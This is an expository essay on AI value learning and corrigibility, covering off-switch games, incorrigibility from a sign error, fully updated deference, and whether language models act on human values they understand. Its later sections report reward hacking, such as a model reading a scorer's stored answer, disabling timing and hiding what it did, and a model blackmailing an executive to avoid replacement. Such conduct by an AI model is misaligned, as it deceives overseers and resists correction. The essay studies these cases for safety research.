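If the assistant always asks, Alice learns nothing about the code from the question. She does best to refuse if she has version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree if she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2. Their average payoff is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Alice then knows that the assistant is asking about newer code, and agrees only if she has version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75.

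Garber and colleagues describe a variant in which the assistant asks Alice less often when she knows more. If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks, but if she can see the whole number, the optimal policy is for it to run one kind of code without asking. Adding one message to those the assistant can send her can also change its policy from always asking to almost never asking. But if it can tell her everything it has seen, there is an optimal policy in which it always defers to her.

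Acting alone serves Alice in these examples if the numbers in the table are right, but if they are wrong, she has lost her chance to stop the assistant when it doesn't ask. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out four conditions under which an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of them are that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

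### Obedience and its price

A robot that always does what it is told can't do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order on every turn and may carry it out or do something else. They prove that the best robot obeys every order only if the human always gives the right one. If she makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders can correct for those mistakes, and eventually it obeys her only when her order is the best one for her. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

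All this assumes that the robot's list of what the person might care about is complete. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed from the robot's model some features that the person cared about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot became more obedient and still outperformed the one that followed every order.

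A simple example shows why a missing feature leads to disobedience. Suppose a robot assumes that Alice values a cup of coffee at some weight times its size. If the weight is positive, she should want a large cup, and if it is negative, a small one. No weight makes a medium cup better than both the others. When Alice orders a medium, the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and brings her something else. If its model also allowed for a favourite size, it could accept that she wants a medium.

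Milli and colleagues suggest a check for such gaps in the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and tests how often the model could have explained each order on its own. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. The check improved results when the model was missing features, but it can't find every fault.

### A minus sign in the wrong place

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a fault that this check would miss. If a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, it records both as the same action. It then seems to predict the person's choices perfectly, so it passes the check and goes on to take the bad action.

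Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action yields either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ without accounting for the possibility that its formula is wrong.

Suppose θ is 1, the formula is faulty, and the human orders the robot to shut down. By the robot's formula, the risky action is worth either 2 or 54 to her, and shutting down is worth 0. Her order therefore looks like a random mistake whichever value θ has, and the robot learns nothing from it. The robot ignores the order and takes the risky action, which results in a loss of 50 for her. This happens in 5 per cent of cases, for an average loss of 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her expected result is negative whatever orders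 she gives.

The proof that an uncertain robot defers assumes that its beliefs about the person's reward are right, given the evidence, so it doesn't cover a robot whose beliefs are wrong. Carey notes that a robot with a wrong prior may also fail to defer. To be sure of deferring, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. But people want an off switch mainly for when something in the machine has gone wrong, and some of those faults will be in the uncertainty that was supposed to make it defer. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate between Milli and colleagues and Carey over whether it is desirable for a robot's deference to depend on its beliefs.

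### Learn first, then stop listening

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. This possibility is central to the objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the problem of fully updated deference.

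Suppose the robot is about to rearrange Alice's cupboards. It assigns probability 0.5 to each of two arrangements she might want. The right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 5 on average. If she switches the robot off, she will do the job herself, a little less thoroughly, which is worth 7. If these were its only options, the robot would let her switch it off. But suppose it could also dodge the switch, watch her cook for a week to learn which arrangement she wants, and then build it. That would be worth perhaps 9 after the delay, so the robot would dodge the switch.

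This is fine for Alice if she does want one of the two arrangements. If she wants her cupboards left alone and the robot has never considered that, it will spend a week watching her and then choose an arrangement she doesn't want. The robot also won't stay open to correction for the whole week. The essay *updated deference* points out that a robot that can foresee learning what it needs already has a reason to avoid the switch today.

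The essay considers designing the robot so that it can't learn its target by watching people. But the robot defers only because it expects people to do well by that target, and if they do, their behaviour reveals something about it. If their behaviour is decent under every target the robot considers, the robot can probably find something that scores better under all of them. If no observation could show which target is right, the robot gains nothing by asking. It will maximise the average over the remaining targets, and so behave as if it had a fixed goal.

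This matters for inverse reinforcement learning because behaviour often fits several reward functions equally well. A commenter in the forum thread *IRL in General Environments* points out that a Bayesian observer will then never become certain, however long it watches. But this uncertainty gives the robot no reason to defer to Alice, because nothing she does with the switch can reduce it.

### Russell's replies

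*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that the objection gives the machine an absurd prior, because a machine can become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers assigned zero probability to every better one. He said the machine should instead start with a weak, broad prior and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime.

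Russell also argued that continuing to watch is itself an action. Unless watching is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot can't be sure that the person would allow it, so the robot has the same reason to propose it and wait as it has with any other action.

In the cupboard example, this depends heavily on the prior. If Alice is rational and wants one of the two arrangements, she has no reason to press the switch, since letting the robot watch and then do the job is worth more to her than doing it herself. A robot with a broad prior would therefore take her reaching for the switch as a sign that she wants something it hadn't thought likely. A robot whose prior allows only the two arrangements has to conclude that she is making a mistake, which gives it a reason to avoid the switch.

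Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to state would have settled on an average far from what they value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't satisfy him, because although it would produce a machine that needs no correction, the same machine with one line of code missing would still refuse to be corrected.

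Russell's last reply was that a near miss could still be very good. If the machine's utility function differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent, he argued, people would get 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far better than they would manage unaided. This is true if the 0.1 per cent measures what people lose, but it is less reassuring if it measures how well the function fits past behaviour. As earlier sections showed, a reward function can fit everything Alice has done and still assign the highest reward to the opposite of what she wants once her surroundings change.

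Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected. The simulations by Milli and colleagues support Russell to a degree, because extra features made the robot more obedient with little loss in performance. But those robots had around ten features, and the researchers knew which ones mattered. A broad prior also wouldn't fix the problem in Carey's minus sign example, because the robot there already had the correct prior over θ.

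### Accepting correction whatever it believes

The alternative is a robot that stops when Alice tells it to, even if it is sure she is wrong. If the robot is right to be 90 per cent sure that the pile is rubbish, obeying Alice, with her 30 per cent error rate, earns 5.7, which is 1.3 less than the 7 it earns by acting alone. If it should have been only 60 per cent sure, obeying earns 1.8 and acting alone loses 2, so obeying is better by 3.8. Obedience is therefore the better policy if there is more than about a one in four chance that the robot is overconfident by this much. A robot that knew about that chance would lower its own estimate and ask Alice anyway, so a rule of obedience helps when Alice or the designer has doubts about the robot that the robot doesn't share.

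Carey tests such a rule on the game with the sign error by hard-coding the robot to shut down when ordered. The human can now tell the robot to take the safe action and then to shut down. She gets 1 if the robot works correctly and 0 if it has the error, for an average of 0.9 instead of a loss.

The difficulty is that the robot still uses its own goal to plan everything it does before the order comes. If there is a route on which nobody can give the order, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tries two repairs, both of which pay the robot for shutting down:

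- A large payment makes the faulty robot shut down, but the sound one then shuts down as well and gets nothing done.
- A payment equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent, an idea that the philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little. It fails if the robot gains even a trivial amount, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

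Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* suggests that these failures aren't limited to Carey's examples. It proves three theorems showing that agents that pursue goals competently and satisfy some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button. They will do this even when they must give up something they value, and more patient agents will give up more. A patient robot that would give up a week's work to keep its switch out of Alice's reach is therefore harder to correct than one that cares only about this morning.

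Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module with code that people could check rigorously. It would work even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions were all wrong. The rest of the robot would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or ignore it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described as an assistance game, but doesn't provide a design.

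## Do language models that know human values also act on them?

The robots in Alice's kitchen pursued objectives that their designers had written down. Chatbot developers instead train a language model on an enormous amount of text and then adjust it until it answers well. The resulting model can explain why Alice would want to keep her mother's letters, which requires inferring what she values. Whether it would leave the letters on the table depends on what its training has made it pursue.

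### Understanding without caring

Soares described this gap in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), years before such chatbots existed. He imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer. The system might steal resources and kidnap people for experiments, and being clever enough to realise that nobody wanted this would not stop it. Similarly, he notes, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this doesn't make them disapprove of contraceptives.

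The comparison shows only that such a gap can exist. Natural selection could hardly favour people who cared about what it selected for, since nobody knew about it until the nineteenth century. Developers, by contrast, can reward a model for acting on what it understands.

Soares also describes a system for which understanding makes things worse. It learns from labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, and has so far concluded that cheap robots imitating happy people are very good. It can predict that more examples would lower its rating of these robots and lead it to build fewer. That would be a loss by its present ratings, so it has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns. Soares wants designers to make the system give a low rating to removing this part, but he knew of no complete proposal for doing so.

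The labelled examples may also leave out something too obvious for people to mention, such as that the happy people should be real. A system with a good model of humans might already have the information to work this out. Soares therefore considers marking part of the system's world model as the operator, writing rules to extract the operator's preferences from that part, and making the system's ratings follow those preferences.

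Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, summarized the gap between knowing human values and acting on them as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he points out that programmers have to write a system's first objective before they fully understand human values. That objective still determines what the system does once it is smart enough to understand those values. Telling it in advance to switch to better values later doesn't help, because the programmers would have to get that instruction right too.

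### What GPT-4 changed

Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people. His argument is about a separate problem, producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, in a form people can inspect and use. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". By 2023, anyone could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concludes that this part of the problem was easier than MIRI had expected, but he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

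Much of the dispute is about how to read Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which imagines a machine that grants wishes exactly as the user specifies them. A user who wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building may see her thrown out of it. Barnett reads the essay as saying that it is hard to get all of the user's judgments into the wish, such as wanting her alive and unburned. Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He says the complexity matters because a complicated preference is harder to give to a system than a simple one.

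A commenter suggested that GPT-4 might have made that preference simple to state, since a program could now ask GPT what is good. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary of his side. Another commenter objected that the instruction "phone a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger would be slow and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model inside the system could read everything the system reads.

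That seems a fair answer to the telephone comparison, but it doesn't settle whether the model's judgments would still be good if a more powerful program searched for whatever the model rated highest. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's general view, wrote in the same discussion that current models do care about people's preferences. He worries about whether they will keep caring about them in new situations and under much stronger optimisation, and whether they also care about other things.

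Later evidence supports Barnett's claim about how much models know. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model answer survey questions in each person's place. On the General Social Survey, the model's answers matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as the participants' own answers two weeks later did. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Both studies tested prediction, which a model can do well without helping anyone.

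### Cheating that a model can recognise

A better test of motivation is a situation in which a model can say what the user wants, but doing something else earns a higher score. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gives models programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

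In one case, METR asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer had calculated the correct answer beforehand. The program that o3 wrote searched the scorer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a step the scorer needed for timing, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so some of its cheating was consistent with what it said the user intended.

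o3 cheated much more often on some tasks than on others. METR detected cheating in 0.7 per cent of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, a broad set of tasks, though it may have missed some cases. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, or because the tasks were harder.

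Perhaps o3 treated the tasks as a game in which exploits were allowed. To test this, METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 50 and 85 per cent. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios, found that their behaviour depended strongly on the wording of the prompt.

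Asking o3 about its plan afterwards doesn't show what it considered while making the plan. METR also has some evidence from o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran a classifier over this reasoning on 2,752 earlier queries and gave METR the 15 highest-scoring examples and 10 random ones. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking and was very similar to what o3 described in its output. This makes it unlikely that o3 cheated by accident, but a model can reason about how to cheat without considering whether the user would object.

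Human participants could earn money for high scores on METR's tasks, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. Participants occasionally used easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Its estimate of how long a task the model could manage ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, notes that OpenAI's system card also acknowledges instances of cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide that it had done so. If that description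 is right, the model probably had some information about what the evaluators would object to, whereas o3 had described its methods openly.

Most counts of cheating provide less evidence about motivation than METR's ten questions to o3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut that the task shouldn't permit, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. The US standards agency NIST doesn't try to judge whether a model understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST describes work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

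*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports that models also cheat outside tests and may cheat more severely when they get stuck. MIRI has a stake in the argument with Barnett, but METR's evidence supports the same basic point, that a model can state a user's intention and act against it. METR's evidence also partly supports Barnett, since METR found no cheating in more than 99 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST.

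### What each stage of training infers

Language models go through several stages of training, and only some of them resemble IRL. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next word in text by a great many authors with different values. A good predictor has to work out what kind of author it is reading, and behaves roughly as if it were calculating

P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | text, author)

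where the sum runs over the kinds of author who might have written the text. Suppose 70 per cent of authors prefer coffee and ask for it nine times in ten, while the rest prefer tea and ask for coffee one time in ten. After "I'd like a cup of", the model should give coffee a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent. If the author has just complained about the smell of coffee, and the chance that they prefer it has fallen to 5 per cent, the probability drops to 14 per cent. The prediction follows the author's tastes, and the model needs none of its own to make it.

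Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. This is behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator without inferring a reward function. Whether the model offers Alice the coffee or asks for some itself depends on what the assistant does in the examples.

Learning from comparisons is much closer to IRL. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, set out the usual method in two steps. People, or another AI system, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt x. The program assumes that these raters are Boltzmann-rational, so that they prefer answer A to answer B with probability

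P(A preferred to B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

and looks for the reward function r that makes their actual choices most probable. This is value inference, and it has familiar limits, since adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a rater who favours answers that merely look correct will mislead it.

In the second step, the program adjusts the model's policy π to earn more of the inferred reward r̂ without moving too far from the policy it started with, π₀. It maximises

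E[ r̂(x, y) ] − κ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is the model's answer, KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and κ sets the price of moving. If the program could solve this perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp( r̂(x, y) / κ )

Suppose a model cheats on a hard programming task one time in 100, and the reward is 1 for cheating and 0 for an honest attempt. With κ at 1, it would cheat less than 3 per cent of the time after training. With κ at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of cheating by e⁵, or about 148, and the model would cheat 60 per cent of the time. The training need not affect the model's ability to say what the user wanted, because the reward for this task doesn't depend on that ability.

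For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the inferred reward with an automatic check that gives 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. The check is only a proxy for what the user wants, so a model that tricks it gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. METR thinks its tests probably resemble this kind of training more than the kind that teaches a model to follow instructions, which would explain why o3 could describe the user's intention and still cheat. o3 received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so on this account it was repeating a strategy that had earned reward in training.

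A developer could penalize a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and cites evidence from OpenAI that models trained this way sometimes learn to cheat in subtler ways. METR thinks fixing each scoring flaw as it is found may be more robust, though harder.

### Can a model pick up goals by imitating people?

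Stuart Russell has argued in public talks since 2023 that imitating human text may itself give a model goals. People write to sell things, win arguments, gain office and find someone to marry. A model that learns to write as they do may come to pursue these aims for itself. This would repeat the coffee mistake on a much larger scale, because the model would have learned f(s, i), in the earlier notation, from millions of authors and set i to itself.

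The argument is plausible, but its conclusion doesn't follow from good prediction alone. A model that continues a salesman's letter has to represent his wish to sell, and may write as persuasively as he does. If the next prompt is a letter from his reluctant customer, the same model will argue against buying. Pretraining seems more likely to produce a large range of roles than one lasting goal. Fine-tuning then makes one role, the helpful assistant, far more common than the others, and the model could acquire some human wants along with that role.

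In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had no obvious reason to reward this, and people in love write such things, so the chatbot may have picked up a similar desire from human writing. But Roose had spent part of a long conversation asking about its hidden desires, so a program with no lasting goals might have produced the same text as a likely continuation. We can't tell from the conversation which explanation is right.

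Experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025 give Russell's argument somewhat more support. Models acting as an office assistant read in company emails that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. People often express a wish to stay alive in their writing, so imitation could explain the blackmail. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid replacement, and many stories feature computers that resist being switched off. Anthropic had also deliberately left the models few other options.

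The cheating on METR's tasks fits Russell's explanation less well. If o3 had only copied what people do, it should have cheated about as rarely as METR's human participants, though they may not be typical of the people whose writing trained it. Training that rewarded high scores explains the difference more directly. Imitation may still have taught the model what cheating looks like and how to do it.

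A cleaner test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training text shows people pursuing things for themselves. This would be hard to arrange because people write almost everything for some purpose.

### Inferring a model's reward

IRL can also treat a language model as the demonstrator. If a program could recover the reward function a trained model pursues, developers might find out whether the model had learned the values they intended. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tried this in 2024. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes their method as a maximum-margin approach in which a neural network turned a language model's internal activations into a score.

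Joselowitz's group recovered reward functions from models trained to produce less toxic language. In the first version of their paper, the best recovered reward predicted human preferences with about 80 per cent accuracy. New models trained on recovered rewards did about as well on toxicity tests as models trained in the ordinary way, or better. The group also found that different reward functions fitted the same model, a problem called partial identifiability. Even an accurate reward might not reveal a model's motive, because a model that avoided insults because it cared about people could answer every test prompt the same way as one that avoided them because raters disliked them.

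Wiliński and colleagues try to turn demonstrations into a reward that people can read. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. As in the adversarial methods described earlier, PARED then trains a discriminator to distinguish the demonstrator's answers from the model's own, but the discriminator's only inputs are these features. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an answer came from the demonstrator. Training the model on this reward changes its answers, so PARED refits the discriminator repeatedly during training.

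The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer the same questions differently for adults and for children. They used 4,000 demonstrations and a separate reward for each audience. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared the answers with those of the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. These are the percentages of comparisons that each version won, leaving out ties:

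| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 71.9 | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| PARED only | 75.3 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Copying, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 68.6 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Copying, then PARED | 80.1 | 91.5 | 85.8 |

Copying worked better than PARED on its own, but PARED improved a model that had already copied the demonstrations. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly made that model worse, so the discriminator seems to have learned something useful about how the demonstrator balanced the features. This didn't hold for every model. With Gemma 3-4B, copying followed by PARED won 61.8 per cent of comparisons, against 75.9 per cent for copying followed by maximising the scores directly. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED on its own did better than copying, winning 64.6 per cent against 57.9.

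Because people can read the reward, Wiliński and colleagues could see how it failed. In one experiment, they stopped refitting the discriminator after its first round. It rewarded longer answers, so during training the model's average answer grew from 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the discriminator scored a random demonstrator's answer above a random model answer only about 8 per cent of the time. The model won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons, far fewer than after copying alone. When the researchers kept refitting the discriminator, answers stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also prevented most of the damage.

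This is a small example of the problem that Barnett's proposal leaves unsolved. The reward separated good answers from ordinary ones until a model was trained to maximise it. The failure was easy to find among eight named features, but it would be much harder to find if the reward were a large language model's evaluation.

PARED's reward also describes how the demonstrator differs from the model rather than everything the demonstrator values. If both are equally polite, politeness may get no weight. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrators in these experiments were other language models, mainly GPT-5.1. The reward for children therefore reflects how GPT-5.1 writes when asked to address a child, and Gemini, rather than children, judged the results.

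## Which of the wants it infers should a machine serve?

Suppose a program has inferred exactly what four people want. One is a heavy smoker who wishes he could quit. One is a sadist who enjoys frightening people. One is so envious of Alice's new kitchen that she would be glad to see it flood. The last spends his evenings watching conspiracy videos, which didn't interest him until a recommendation program started showing them to him.

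A man's behaviour can be good evidence for the descriptive claim that he wants a cigarette. The normative claim that a machine should get him one follows only with a further premise, such as that machines should give people what they want. The designer of an assistance game adds that premise by writing the person's reward function into the robot's objective. Few people would object when the person wants coffee, but the following four cases are harder.

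### What people want now

Russell defends a broad form of the premise. The first of three principles Quanta Magazine quotes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019) is that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.

One argument for serving people's own preferences is that a machine that overrides them has to follow someone else's judgment, probably its designer's. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi wrote that most people raised in slave-holding or caste societies claimed a clear moral intuition that their society's practices were justified. A designer today could be equally confident in a mistaken judgment.

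Satisfying people's preferences is also more demanding than making them feel content. Hare argues in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that frustrating a person's desire harms him even if he never finds out. If a dying man wants above all that his children not starve, a machine that serves this want has to feed them and can't just reassure him with a lie.

But the smoker has two actual preferences. He wants a cigarette, and he wants not to want one. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such a person an unwilling addict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. These can conflict, and a rule to satisfy actual preferences doesn't settle which layer should take priority. If the machine goes by how strongly each desire affects his behaviour,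 it will serve his desire to smoke, which he acts on twenty times a day.

Asking him may not settle it either, because his answer can depend on when the machine asks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

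### What people would want if they knew more

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so a machine that followed Railton's account would bring him those.

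This account lets a machine go against what someone asks for while still deferring to that person's own point of view. It gives a plausible answer for the smoker, whose better-informed self would presumably want him to quit. It may also help the man with the conspiracy videos, who might lose interest if he knew they were false. It helps less with the sadist, who may already know exactly how frightened his victims are and enjoy their fear.

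Two critics doubted that a fully informed self could serve as a person's adviser. David Sobel argued in 1994 that to compare all the lives a person could lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences depend on not having had others. For example, someone who has lived in ten cities can't fully know what life is like for a person who has never left the village. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that absorbing so much information might make someone a very different person, and it isn't clear why that new person's advice should have any special authority over the original person.

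It is also hard to decide which wants to serve when a person's values change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) treats informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also take up an art form to develop a taste for it, or their values simply drift. In these cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

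A machine also cannot observe an idealised person. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to find out what such a person would want. The machine could correct for all the biases in what people do and say, but this requires a model of human error that nobody has. Or it could put people in conditions where they judge without bias, but the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described an ideal observer in 1952, thought such an observer would have to be omniscient.

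The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999) would go beyond informed preferences, because even informed people can be irrational, for instance by caring too little about their future welfare. Smokers may well do this. But a machine that sets aside even what a person would want with full information is relying on someone else's view of what is good for them. Modest idealisation is much easier to defend. A waiter who warns a customer that the sauce contains nuts, and then lets her choose, informs her without having to guess what she would order if she knew everything.

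### Wanting other people to be worse off

Harsanyi built his moral theory on people's preferences, but he excluded those that came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought morality was based on goodwill towards everyone, and argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. A sadist's other wants still count, so a machine that followed Harsanyi's theory would bring a sadist coffee but wouldn't help him frighten anyone.

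In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell similarly recommends giving zero weight to sadism, pride and envy. This differs from leaving the sadist's want in the machine's objective but forbidding crimes. Quanta Magazine points out that AI systems tend to find ways around prohibitions, much as wealthy people find loopholes in tax law. A machine that still gained something from frightening people would have a reason to look for legal ways to do it.

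Envy is harder to separate out. Let w be the neighbour's own well-being and v be Alice's. If the neighbour minds each unit by which Alice is ahead half as much as she values a unit of her own well-being, her reward is

w − 0.5(v − w) = 1.5w − 0.5v

Dividing by 1.5 gives w − v/3 and leaves her choices unchanged. She therefore makes the same choices as someone who never compares herself with Alice but takes a little pleasure in harming Alice. A designer who wanted to exclude sadism but tolerate envy couldn't tell the two apart from such choices.

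Excluding envy altogether would affect much of ordinary life. Some goods are positional, meaning that people value them for putting their owners ahead of others. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, reads *Human Compatible* as perhaps giving envy less weight because not everyone can be ahead. But a runner who wants to win also wants the others to lose, and a burglary victim may want the burglar to go to prison. Most people wouldn't call either malicious. A designer has to decide which wants of this kind to exclude, and can't do that by measuring how strong they are.

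Ng would also leave some benevolent preferences out of decisions about society. He would count the happiness that people get from seeing others do well, but not concern for others that goes beyond its effect on their own happiness. One reason is to avoid counting the same welfare twice. If Alice's wish for her nephew to thrive counts in addition to his own, a child with five devoted aunts gets more weight than an orphan.

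### Making people easier to please

In the assistance game, θ stands for what the human wants and never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change and let the machine's actions affect it. In their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the transition rule is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The transition function gives the probability that action a leads to state s′ and leaves the person with wants θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be bad by a person's current wants and good by their later ones. The designer must choose which wants to use when scoring the machine.

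One of the paper's examples fits the man with the conspiracy videos. Each day, a program either shows him videos or leaves him alone. By his original wants, a day without videos is worth 10 and a day with them is worth −100. But a day of videos gives him new wants, by which another day of them is worth 100 and a day without is worth −100. A day without videos brings back his original wants. Over three days, the scores are:

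| Wants used for the score | No videos | Videos every day | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the start of each day | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows videos |
| Those he has at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Shows videos |
| Those he had at the beginning | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Leaves him alone |

The program gains by changing him because it can then earn 100 a day from him instead of 10. If it uses the wants he has at the end, a single day is enough to make the change worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbot training can resemble this second rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery has already affected them.

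Whether it is safer to serve his original wants depends on when the program starts serving him. If he already loves the videos, it will serve that want by keeping him watching. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

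Making the program plan over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. Over two days, showing the videos earns 0 under the first rule and leaving him alone earns 20, so the program leaves him alone. But clickbait earns its reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later. A program that plans only one step ahead will therefore choose clickbait, which it might avoid if it planned further ahead.

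Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or makes the machine too cautious. The most cautious rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. In the video example, this rule allows the program only to do nothing.

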